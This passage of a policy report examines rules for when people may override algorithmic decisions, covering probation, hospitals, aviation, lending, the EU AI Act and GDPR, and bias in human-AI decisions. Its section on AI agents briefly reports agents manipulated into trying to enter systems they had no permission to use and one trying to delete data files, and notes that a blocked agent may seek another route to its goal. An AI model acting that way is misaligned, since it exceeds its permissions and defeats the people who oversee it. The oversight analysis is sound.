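| Free discretion | Override whenever you think it right | Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city |
| Closed list of reasons | Override on these grounds | Sex offences in US federal probation |
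| Written reasons and a second signature | Justify the override and get approval | Other overrides in US federal probation |
| Cap | Override only so often, or by so much | Alleged targets at a US health insurer |
| Mandatory review | Stop and look when a trigger is met | Drug alerts in hospitals |
| One direction only | Change the result one way, never the other | Eligibility findings for Canadian visas |
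| Discretion by record | Override if your past overrides turned out well | Personal lending limits at banks |
| Fixed precedence | Follow the machine, or the person, whenever they conflict | Collision avoidance in aircraft |

Many organisations combine several of these rules. Few have tested two rules side by side, so there is more evidence on how each rule worked in one place than on which rule is best.

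### Free discretion

Reviewers with similar written discretion override at very different rates, and even full discretion can result in almost no overrides. The mid-Atlantic bail judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations. In Poland's employment service, where some managers discouraged overrides, advisers changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the categories the algorithm gave job seekers, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. The EDPS adds that staff may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right, or may feel unqualified to challenge it.

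### Lists, written reasons and second signatures

US federal probation has one of the best-documented override rules. Officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which gives each person 0 to 18 points based on 15 factors, including criminal history, employment and drug use. The total places the person in one of four risk levels, which guide how closely officers supervise them. Officers may change the level on four listed grounds: a sex offence, persistent violence, severe mental illness, and a long criminal record at a young age. To change it for any other reason, they must write a full justification. A supervisor must approve every override, and under the policy overrides should be rare.

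Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under this rule. Officers changed the risk level of 10.6 per cent of them, and about half of these changes were on the listed grounds. Nearly all the changes raised the level, and the adjusted levels predicted rearrest within two years less well than the original ones.

The list was part of the problem. Officers raised many people to the highest level because of a sex offence, but only 13.6 per cent of people with this kind of override were rearrested, compared with 18.9 per cent of everyone in the study. A closed list makes officers more consistent, so a ground that is a poor guide to risk leads to mistakes about nearly everyone it covers.

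Written reasons did not keep out weak arguments either. In *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten sorted the justifications in an earlier set of 58,524 assessments. Of the 3,121 overrides that officers had filed as discretionary, 45 per cent actually cited one of the listed grounds. Among the rest, 35 per cent cited drug or alcohol problems, 12 per cent employment and 11 per cent criminal history, all of which the PCRA already counts. Others cited electronic monitoring or unpaid financial penalties, which may have more to do with an officer's workload than with risk, but supervisors had approved all of these overrides.

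The officers may deserve less criticism than these results suggest. They may watch sex offenders closely because even an unlikely new offence would do great harm, but this would count as a bad prediction in a study that measures rearrests. Close supervision may also prevent some offences, which would make the people whose levels officers raised look safer than they were. Every officer needed a second signature, so the studies can't show whether overrides would have been worse without one.

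Overrides can be common even when they require a second signature. Workers at the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline needed one to decline cases with a mandatory flag, and they still declined about a third of those cases.

Cohen and colleagues also review six earlier studies of overrides in probation and youth justice, none of which found that overrides improved prediction. In one Canadian study of 3,646 people, officers lowered risk levels more often than they raised them (144 people compared with 93), and prediction for this group still got worse. Officers' habit of raising levels therefore doesn't fully explain the federal results. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, the loss of accuracy was too small to be statistically significant.

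### Overrides in one direction

Overrides of Canada's automatic visa findings can only go against the applicant. Federal probation allows overrides in both directions, but in practice they also go mostly against the person being assessed. In the earlier of the two probation studies, officers lowered the risk level of only 0.2 per cent of high-risk people.

One-way rules turn random mistakes into a systematic error. Suppose a tool assigns 100 people to the correct supervision levels, and an officer wrongly thinks that ten of them belong at a higher level and ten at a lower one. If the officer may only raise levels, ten people get too much supervision and nobody gets too little, so the group as a whole is supervised more strictly than the policy intended. An organisation may accept this where one kind of error is much worse than the other. But it could get the same caution by changing the action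 threshold, which would treat people with the same risk alike.

### Mandatory review when a trigger is met

Hospital prescribing software interrupts a doctor when an order triggers a warning, for example because two drugs interact. The doctor must respond to the warning before continuing, and may have to pick a reason for overriding it. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

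Doctors may have good reason to override alerts at those rates, because many alerts concern risks that the doctor already knows about or that don't apply to the patient. If only five alerts in 100 matter, a doctor who overrides 90 may be right every time. But a doctor who has dismissed 90 pointless alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it. Each unnecessary trigger makes the others less effective, because people can respond to a trigger without thinking about it.

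### Deciding in advance who prevails

On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen, Germany. A controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seconds later, the jet's collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, while the cargo plane's system instructed its crew to descend. The jet's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made explicit that pilots must follow the system when it conflicts with a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

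This rule suits aviation for several reasons. Crews have only seconds to act, and the systems on the two planes coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. A pilot who overrides the instruction, even for a sensible reason, can cancel out the other plane's manoeuvre. The controller at Überlingen also did not know what instructions the systems had given.

Giving the machine precedence worked much worse in British schools. In 2020 the exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised grades with an algorithm based on schools' past results. The EDPS reports that about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, that disadvantaged students were hit hardest, and that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Teachers' predictions can be too generous, so 40 per cent is not an error rate. But nobody had to decide in seconds,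 and teachers knew things about individual students that a school's past results could not show.

### Caps and the price of an override

A cap can limit the size or number of overrides. In a lawsuit filed in 2023 against the US health insurer UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs allege a limit on size. They say that its subsidiary naviHealth told staff to keep patients' stays in nursing facilities within 1 per cent of the length that an algorithm predicted, and disciplined those who didn't. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. If staff had to meet this target for each patient, they had almost no discretion, since 1 per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. They would have had more if the target applied to the average stay.

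When a rule limits the number of overrides, a reviewer has to decide whether to use one now or save it for a better case. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, study this choice with a mathematical model of homelessness services. In each period, two households need the one available place, and the more vulnerable household gets it by default. The caseworker can use an override to give the place to the other household, which produces a gain if that household would benefit more. The caseworker has a fixed number of overrides for a fixed number of periods.

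The simplest case has two periods and one override, and the easiest way to solve it is to start at the end:

1. In the second period, a saved override has no later use, so the caseworker uses it if it brings any gain at all. Before seeing the households, the caseworker can expect an average gain of E[Δ], where Δ is the gain from an override and counts as zero when the default is already best.
2. In the first period, using the override brings today's gain, Δ₁, and leaves nothing for the second period.
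3. Saving it brings nothing today and E[Δ] on average in the second period.

The caseworker should therefore override in the first period only if

Δ₁ ≥ E[Δ]

Suppose an override would gain nothing in half of all periods and 1 unit in the other half. E[Δ] is then 0.5, so the caseworker should use the override at the first opportunity. Now suppose the gain is still zero half the time, but is 1 unit in 45 per cent of periods and 20 units in 5 per cent, perhaps because a place would get a family away from immediate danger. E[Δ] rises to 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or 1.45. The caseworker should now forgo a gain of 1 unit in the first period and save the override in case a family in danger arrives.

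With more periods and more overrides, the same reasoning gives a general threshold:

threshold = (future value with *k* overrides left) − (future value with *k* − 1 left)

Here *k* is the number of overrides the caseworker has now, and both values are expected totals from the next period onwards. Multiplying every gain by 100 also multiplies the threshold by 100, so the caseworker overrides just as often. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, how often the best policy overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not its scale. The caseworker should override early and routinely if gains are all fairly similar, but wait if a few are enormous.

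Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelters or transitional housing, which was scarcer and gave more support. The caseworkers had no scoring tool to override and used their own judgment. The researchers therefore trained a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household to reconstruct the caseworkers' usual rule, and counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction.

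Caseworkers' overrides varied with the number of free places. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would send the household to a shelter instead were 19 per cent lower if 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week. This fits the model, in which an override has a smaller downside when there are more places to spare. The odds of an override were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common in October, the start of the federal fiscal year, than in most later months.

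The St. Louis records can't show that caseworkers were managing a budget of overrides. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that almost any theory in which scarcity affects decisions would predict the link between overrides and free places. Households that waited over the weekend may have been in worse shape by Monday, which could explain the weekly pattern. Some of the "overrides" may only be cases where the tree failed to capture the usual rule. The researchers also did not observe whether any override helped anyone.

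In the model, caps also create a fairness problem. The threshold for an override depends on the remaining overrides and time, so two identical households can get different decisions because one arrived a week later. A bank with a monthly cap would have to explain this to an applicant whose loan officer had run out of overrides.

A cap on overrides can still help if reviewers know which of their overrides are strongest. With a cap of one override, the loan officer who saw one real job loss and ten false warning signs would save the bank 3.5 units instead of losing it 1.5, as long as the officer ranked the job loss first.

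### Discretion that depends on a reviewer's record

Banks commonly give each loan officer a personal lending limit based on experience and past results. They could set personal limits on overrides in the same way, and the large differences between bail judges suggest that this might help a lot. But published tests of such a rule are hard to find, and small numbers of overrides per person make it difficult to apply.

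Suppose a bank lets officers keep approving applicants the system would refuse, as long as no more than 3 of their last 20 such loans defaulted. A good officer, whose approvals default 15 per cent of the time, gains the bank 0.25 units per loan. A bad officer, whose approvals default 25 per cent of the time, loses it the same amount. By chance alone, 35 per cent of good officers would fail the test and 23 per cent of bad ones would pass. The bank would also have to wait for the loans to be repaid, and couldn't use the test on refusals because of the selective labels problem.

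### Approving the actions of AI agents

An *AI agent* carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, sending messages and moving money. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets global standards for financial regulation, published final guidance on how banks and other financial firms should use AI. The FSB advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval and to supervise higher-risk uses more closely, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

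The guidance is voluntary. In a case study in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

The FSB's June draft gives more detail on possible triggers. A firm might require approval for high-risk actions and for any step outside the task a person set. It might also require two people to authorise payments above a certain value, or keep agents from making payments directly. JPMorgan Chase's response to the FSB lists similar controls, including "escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions". Both documents describe good practice, but neither shows how many harmful actions such triggers catch.

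Approving an agent's actions differs from reviewing a single recommendation partly because small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all of them right only 37 per cent of the time. Reviewing every step is rarely practical. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's draft recommendations.

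A firm can choose its triggers by comparing the cost of a check with the loss it might prevent. Suppose an agent sends 1 payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, each error costs 500 units, and each check costs 0.05 units in officer time. The expected loss is 0.5 units per payment, so checking is worthwhile if the officer catches more than a tenth of the errors. If the agent looks up the wrong file just as often, but each error costs 1 unit, the expected loss is 0.001 units per lookup, so checking every lookup is not worthwhile.

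**Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each acceptable.** If payments above £10,000 need approval, an agent can make three payments of £4,000 to the same account without it. The limit should therefore apply to the running total as well as to each payment.

**Timing also matters more with agents.** A reviewer can change a loan recommendation at any point before the bank acts on it, but an agent may have sent the money before anyone looks. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports the Financial Stability Board's warning that agents could stray from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene. A person therefore has to approve any action that is hard to reverse before the agent takes it. Refusing approval halfway through a task can also cause damage, for example if the agent has closed a customer's old account but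 not yet opened the new one.

**Blocking an action may not stop an agent from pursuing its goal.** A loan officer who overrides a recommendation replaces it with their own decision, but an agent whose action is blocked may look for another way to reach the same goal. The reviewer therefore needs the power to change or stop the task, and a log of what the agent has already done.

Reviewers can sometimes do more good by approving the rules an agent proposes than by approving its individual actions. The FSB's draft describes a large bank whose agent looks for new kinds of fraud and suggests rules for detecting them. Analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to create or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses over half a year were more than 20 per cent lower than in the same period a year earlier, although the figures don't show how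 much the analysts' approval contributed. This approach lets people review the agent's work when they have time to think, but a bad rule that an analyst approves could block thousands of legitimate payments.

Too many approval requests could have the same effect as too many drug alerts. The draft advises firms to investigate when staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, or override them so often that the agent may be at fault.

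### A specimen rule for the lending desk

The rule below is an example based on the evidence so far. No bank has tested it, and a real bank would have to set its own numbers. In the example, the desk's action threshold is a 20 per cent risk of default.

| Part | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | First correct any wrong data and run the score again. Then override only if a specific fact that the score doesn't use moves the risk across 20 per cent, in either direction. | Probation officers often gave reasons that the score already counted. |
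| Evidence required | Attach a document or name a source that a colleague can check. Check the fact against the list of the score's inputs, and write down the risk before and after. | A hunch can't meet this test, and the two estimates show whether the officer disagrees with the score or with the threshold. |
| Authority | An officer may override alone if the system's estimate is between 10 and 35 per cent. Outside that range, a second officer must first assess the evidence without seeing the first officer's conclusion. | Far from the threshold, only a strong fact can change the best decision. |
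| Time allowed | Decide within two working days. If time runs out, the file goes to the second officer, who has one more day. | A busy officer should not turn the system's recommendation into the final decision by doing nothing. |
| Record | Log the fact, its source, both estimates, the decision and the names of the officers. Do the same when an officer considers an override and rejects it. | The bank needs both kinds of case to learn whether overrides help. |
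| Escalation | If a refusal looks unlawful, stop and send it to the legal team the same day. If the same missing fact appears in three files in a month, report it to the team that maintains the score. | Other applicants probably have the same problem. |

The rule does not limit how many overrides an officer can make, because a limit would let an applicant's result depend on how many the officer had left. It also gives every officer the same authority, because the bank would need many repaid and defaulted loans before it could tell whether an officer's overrides succeeded through skill or luck. Officers cannot override a decision because they disagree with the bank's threshold.

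## What does the law require of the person who can override?

The laws described here cover whether a person must be involved and what that person must be able to do. Unlike the lending desk's rule, none of them specifies when to override.

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, explains that under UK data protection law, human review can determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated" and can also be a safeguard that an organisation must provide. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk, whether a person or the system makes the final decision.

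### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide who qualifies for public benefits. The Act divides duties for these systems between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output correctly. It must also let them override an output in any particular situation and stop the system. These requirements concern what reviewers can do, so a provider could comply even if no reviewer ever overrode anything.

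*Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, although a court might treat enough time as part of the necessary support. Deployers are otherwise free to organise their own staff and resources. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says how companies should do this or who the person should be.

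One part of Article 14 does control the outcome of individual cases. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent will get through. A false match can do great harm in policing, migration, border control and asylum, but national or EU law can drop the two-person rule in those fields if it considers the rule disproportionate.

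Most of these duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law published in July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as lending and hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

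### Decisions made without a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it covers decisions made by simple automated rules as well as by AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

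Organisations can try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process, but courts have limited how far this works. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. So having an officer at the end of the process may not be enough to take a credit score outside Article 22.

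Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no evidence that their involvement was much more than symbolic. In February 2025 the EU court added that people can demand an explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Without an explanation, an applicant would struggle to tell a reviewer what the system got wrong.

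The UK's rules are now more permissive. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, allow most significant decisions to be fully automated. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". It doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations to settle particular cases.

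Human involvement must be meaningful for each person affected. *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK regulator ICO's guidance on hiring, requires it for every candidate, not just the highest scorers, and doesn't count designing the scoring model as involvement. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a recruiter carefully reads the 50 applications with the best scores. The other 450 applicants have received solely automated rejections. The same problem arises whenever an organisation sends only its uncertain cases to reviewers.

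Employers often don't realise this. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

### Canada and the US states

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the person's role depends on the decision's impact. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the directive's 2021 wording, which requires specific points for human intervention in federal decisions with a high or very high impact, and requires a human to make the final decision. Later revisions still require a human to make the final decision. Decisions with less impact can be fully automatic, as some of IRCC's travel authorisations are.

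Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes two US state laws passed in 2025, both now in effect. Virginia's law forbids using AI to make critical criminal justice decisions without human involvement. Kentucky's law, which covers the public sector, makes human review depend on the AI system's risk and use. A Washington State law in effect since 2021 allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

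California defines the reviewer's job in more detail. Under privacy rules that businesses must follow from January 2027, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. These requirements exclude a reviewer who never opens the file, but they don't require the reviewer to reach a good decision.

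### What makes involvement meaningful

Three official bodies have tried to describe meaningful involvement in more detail. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) focuses on information and the freedom to use it. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), advises organisations to let reviewers consider facts that the algorithm doesn't use. If reviewers aren't free to do so, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes a payment look like fraud.

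The AP accepts that this freedom needs limits, because reviewers have biases of their own and asking for more information can intrude on someone's privacy. It also recognises that reviewers may find it hard to defend their judgment against an algorithm's score. For example, an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership may start to doubt that view if an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 for leadership based on a cover letter.

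All the serious tests include **authority** and **competence**, but formal authority is easy to give and to undermine. Outside experts can face similar obstacles. The EDPS reports that when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Ofqual's grading algorithm, it met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. **Time** gets less attention in the statutes, though the AP treats workload and timing as parts of the design. The law firm DLA Piper describes workflows in which a policy document puts a person "in the loop" but the person has little time, information or power in practice.

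The UK Parliament's human rights committee added **independence** in September 2026. According to Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available.

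The reviewer's independence from the employer also matters. In another of the AP's examples, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells both the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. Those reviewers could repeat the system's bias even if they had all the information and time they needed.

The EDPS differs from the other two because it defines oversight partly by its results. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges would fail that standard, although they had full authority and plenty of experience. However, the EDPS says it is not interpreting the law. An organisation also can't apply the standard without measuring the effects of its overrides.

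### One loan application under two laws

Suppose the lending desk is in the Netherlands after December 2027, when both laws will apply. The system recommends refusing the first applicant, whose good rent record makes approval the better decision. It recommends approving a second applicant, who has a 10 per cent risk.

| What the officer does | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Better decision for the bank? |
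|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first applicant without opening the file | Probably solely automated | Can comply if the officer had the training, authority and support to do more | No |
| Studies the rent record and refuses her anyway | Meaningful involvement | Complies | No |
| Studies the rent record and approves her | Meaningful involvement | Complies | Yes |
| Studies the second applicant's file and refuses on a hunch | Meaningful involvement | Complies | No |

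Three of the four decisions are mistakes, and Article 22 is likely to apply to only one of them. In that case, the bank might still rely on the contract exception and offer the applicant a human review, in which another officer could study the rent record and refuse her again. Other laws, such as those on discrimination, might forbid some refusals, but the officer would not learn from either of these two regimes that the rent record should have changed the decision.

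Some of this vagueness is justified. The same articles apply to banks, employers and hospitals, where errors have different consequences, so a single legal threshold would suit few of them. Legislators could still require each organisation to write its own criterion for overriding. The AP comes close when it suggests that organisations ask on what basis reviewers should go against the algorithm, but it leaves the organisations to find the answer.

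Green reports that European and UK guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that decisions are really automated. Such guidance could encourage harmful overrides. If 5 of a system's 100 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who overrides 15 to look independent will overturn at least 10 correct ones.

### Why require a person at all?

Lawmakers usually give three reasons for requiring a person to review AI decisions, and each requires something different of the reviewer. The most obvious reason is to correct errors. Whether review does this is a question about results, so evidence can answer it for a particular system and its reviewers.

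Another reason is to give the individual a hearing. Green describes a widely held principle that government decisions should respond to a person's circumstances, but an algorithm applies rules fixed in advance. A jobseeker may want to explain a gap in her work history to someone who can understand it and change the result. She could reasonably want this even if reviewers were no more accurate than the system. Scholars disagree about how broadly the principle applies, and Green cites one who advises against a general right to a human decision.

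The third reason is accountability. A person can give reasons and answer for a decision in a way that software can't. But this works only if that person also had control over the decision. A caseworker with two minutes per file has little control over a system that senior managers bought and configured.

### Green's objection

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" involvement. His first objection is that most research shows people can't reliably provide this oversight, partly because of automation bias and poor judgment about when to override.

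Green's second objection is that the policies make flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it changes none. In his view, a court that doubted the tool's accuracy should have barred judges from using it until it improved.

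Human oversight can also shift blame down to the people who use a system. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen the technology.

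Better reviewers wouldn't answer all of Green's objections. Some critics think facial recognition is unjust even when it is accurate, because it expands surveillance. A reviewer who corrected every false match would not solve that problem, and might make the system harder to oppose.

### What Green would do instead

Green would make the agency prove its case before it uses an algorithm, in two stages. First, the agency publishes a written justification:

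1. It checks whether the use should be banned outright, however accurate the algorithm is.
2. It considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.
3. If people and the algorithm will work together, it tests whether the combination improves decisions. The tests start with members of the public in a laboratory and continue with the professionals who would use the system.
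4. It plans how to monitor reviewers after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can reject it. Green's model for this is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Green would rely mostly on the algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should decide unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

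Testing people and algorithms together before launch would have exposed some of the problems described in earlier sections. A trial in Dane County before it adopted the bail tool could have shown that the tool didn't significantly reduce new crime. In 2022, Green found no policy that required such tests, though several required impact assessments of the algorithm.

### Replies to Green

Green's reading of the evidence now looks somewhat too pessimistic. He acknowledged that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, and later studies have found more reviewers who improve decisions, including a tenth of the mid-Atlantic bail judges and the doctors who treated internal bleeding. These findings support testing oversight in each setting, as Green proposes, but they don't justify laws that simply assume it works.

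He also argues that if an algorithm ignores something essential to a decision, the agency should change the algorithm or stop using it. That is sensible for facts that come up often. But no designer can list every rare fact that might decide a case, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, so even a very good system needs a way for a person to intervene.

His default also has a drawback, because people would keep deciding alone while the agency gathered evidence, and they may decide worse alone than with an imperfect system. The hiring test described earlier helped firms even though managers often overruled it unwisely. Under Green's standard, employers might have had to wait for that benefit. Green would reply that agencies can improve human decisions in other ways in the meantime. His second stage is also hard to apply to a private bank, which has no elected council to approve its lending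 software.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than keeping a human in the loop. A bank that is accountable for results can't excuse a bad lending system by pointing to the officer who approved each decision, and it is free to put its reviewers where they help most. The Board's October guidance still advises firms to require human approval for an AI agent's riskier actions.

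Like Green, these regulators place responsibility on the institution instead of the individual reviewer. They differ mainly in timing, because Green wants proof before anyone is affected, while accountability for results can come after the harm. Accountability for results also requires that someone can see those results, which the selective labels problem often prevents.

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights is closer to Green's view. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and argues that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm. It calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator, and Crick notes that the committee also wants prior approval for high-risk systems. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry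 of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

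## How do human and machine biases combine and accumulate?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Oversight can protect people from discrimination only if reviewers remove more bias than they add. A *disparity* is a difference between groups in decisions or in errors, measured at a stated step of the joint process. Studies have found both overrides that narrow the disparity in a system's recommendations and overrides that widen it.

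### The European Commission experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on this question with professionals. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work, and they received money and decided how much to give back as a stand-in for repaying a loan.

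The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" system used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system left out gender and nationality, which made it less accurate (about 85 per cent, against 91 or 92).

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the applicants they chose did well. A third had no AI, a third saw the fair system's grades, and a third saw the generic system's grades. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

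Despite this warning, professionals relied on the generic system as much as others relied on the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but did not reduce the preference for Germans. The generic system led professionals to favour men over women, and Germans over Italians.

The professionals had said beforehand what kinds of applicant they favoured, and these preferences also affected their choices, about equally whether they used the fair system, the generic system or neither. Their biases and the system's therefore added up. Someone who preferred German applicants still favoured them when using the fair system, and when using the generic system was also influenced by its bias towards Germans.

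All this happened even though people didn't rely on the systems much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system. Evidently, a discriminatory system can change who gets chosen even when reviewers often override it.

The task was artificial, and the professionals had no interview or application letter, which might have told them more. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override, and complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out.

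Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that organisations review overrides for bias, monitor the outcomes of decisions made with AI, and direct reviewers towards factors that only a person can judge. A longer report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), adds that reviewers should have a way to justify their overrides. The EU Policy Lab also recommends showing reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

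The experiment built in a conflict between fairness and pay. The generic system predicted better, so a professional who overrode it to avoid discriminating could expect to earn less. The guidance would have to settle this conflict, because telling reviewers to override unfair recommendations won't help much if they earn more by accepting them.

### Mirroring a biased system

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 participants chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with a neutral system, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they also favoured that group, up to 90 per cent of the time.

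The study's design probably explains much of the difference from the European result. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little to go on except the recommendation, and they were not hiring professionals. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

An AI system's own bias may not predict the bias of the decisions people make with it. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, asked people to read eight short biographies and pick the four that belonged to members of a given occupation, such as surgeons. Two AI models gave similarly accurate recommendations, but one reduced the gender bias in people's choices and the other increased it. People followed the two models to different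 degrees, although the screen was identical for both and did not show which model they had.

### Child-welfare workers

Workers at the Allegheny County child welfare hotline kept much of the risk tool's racial disparity out of their decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high risk score. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) corrected the figures after the county supplied better data.

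| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
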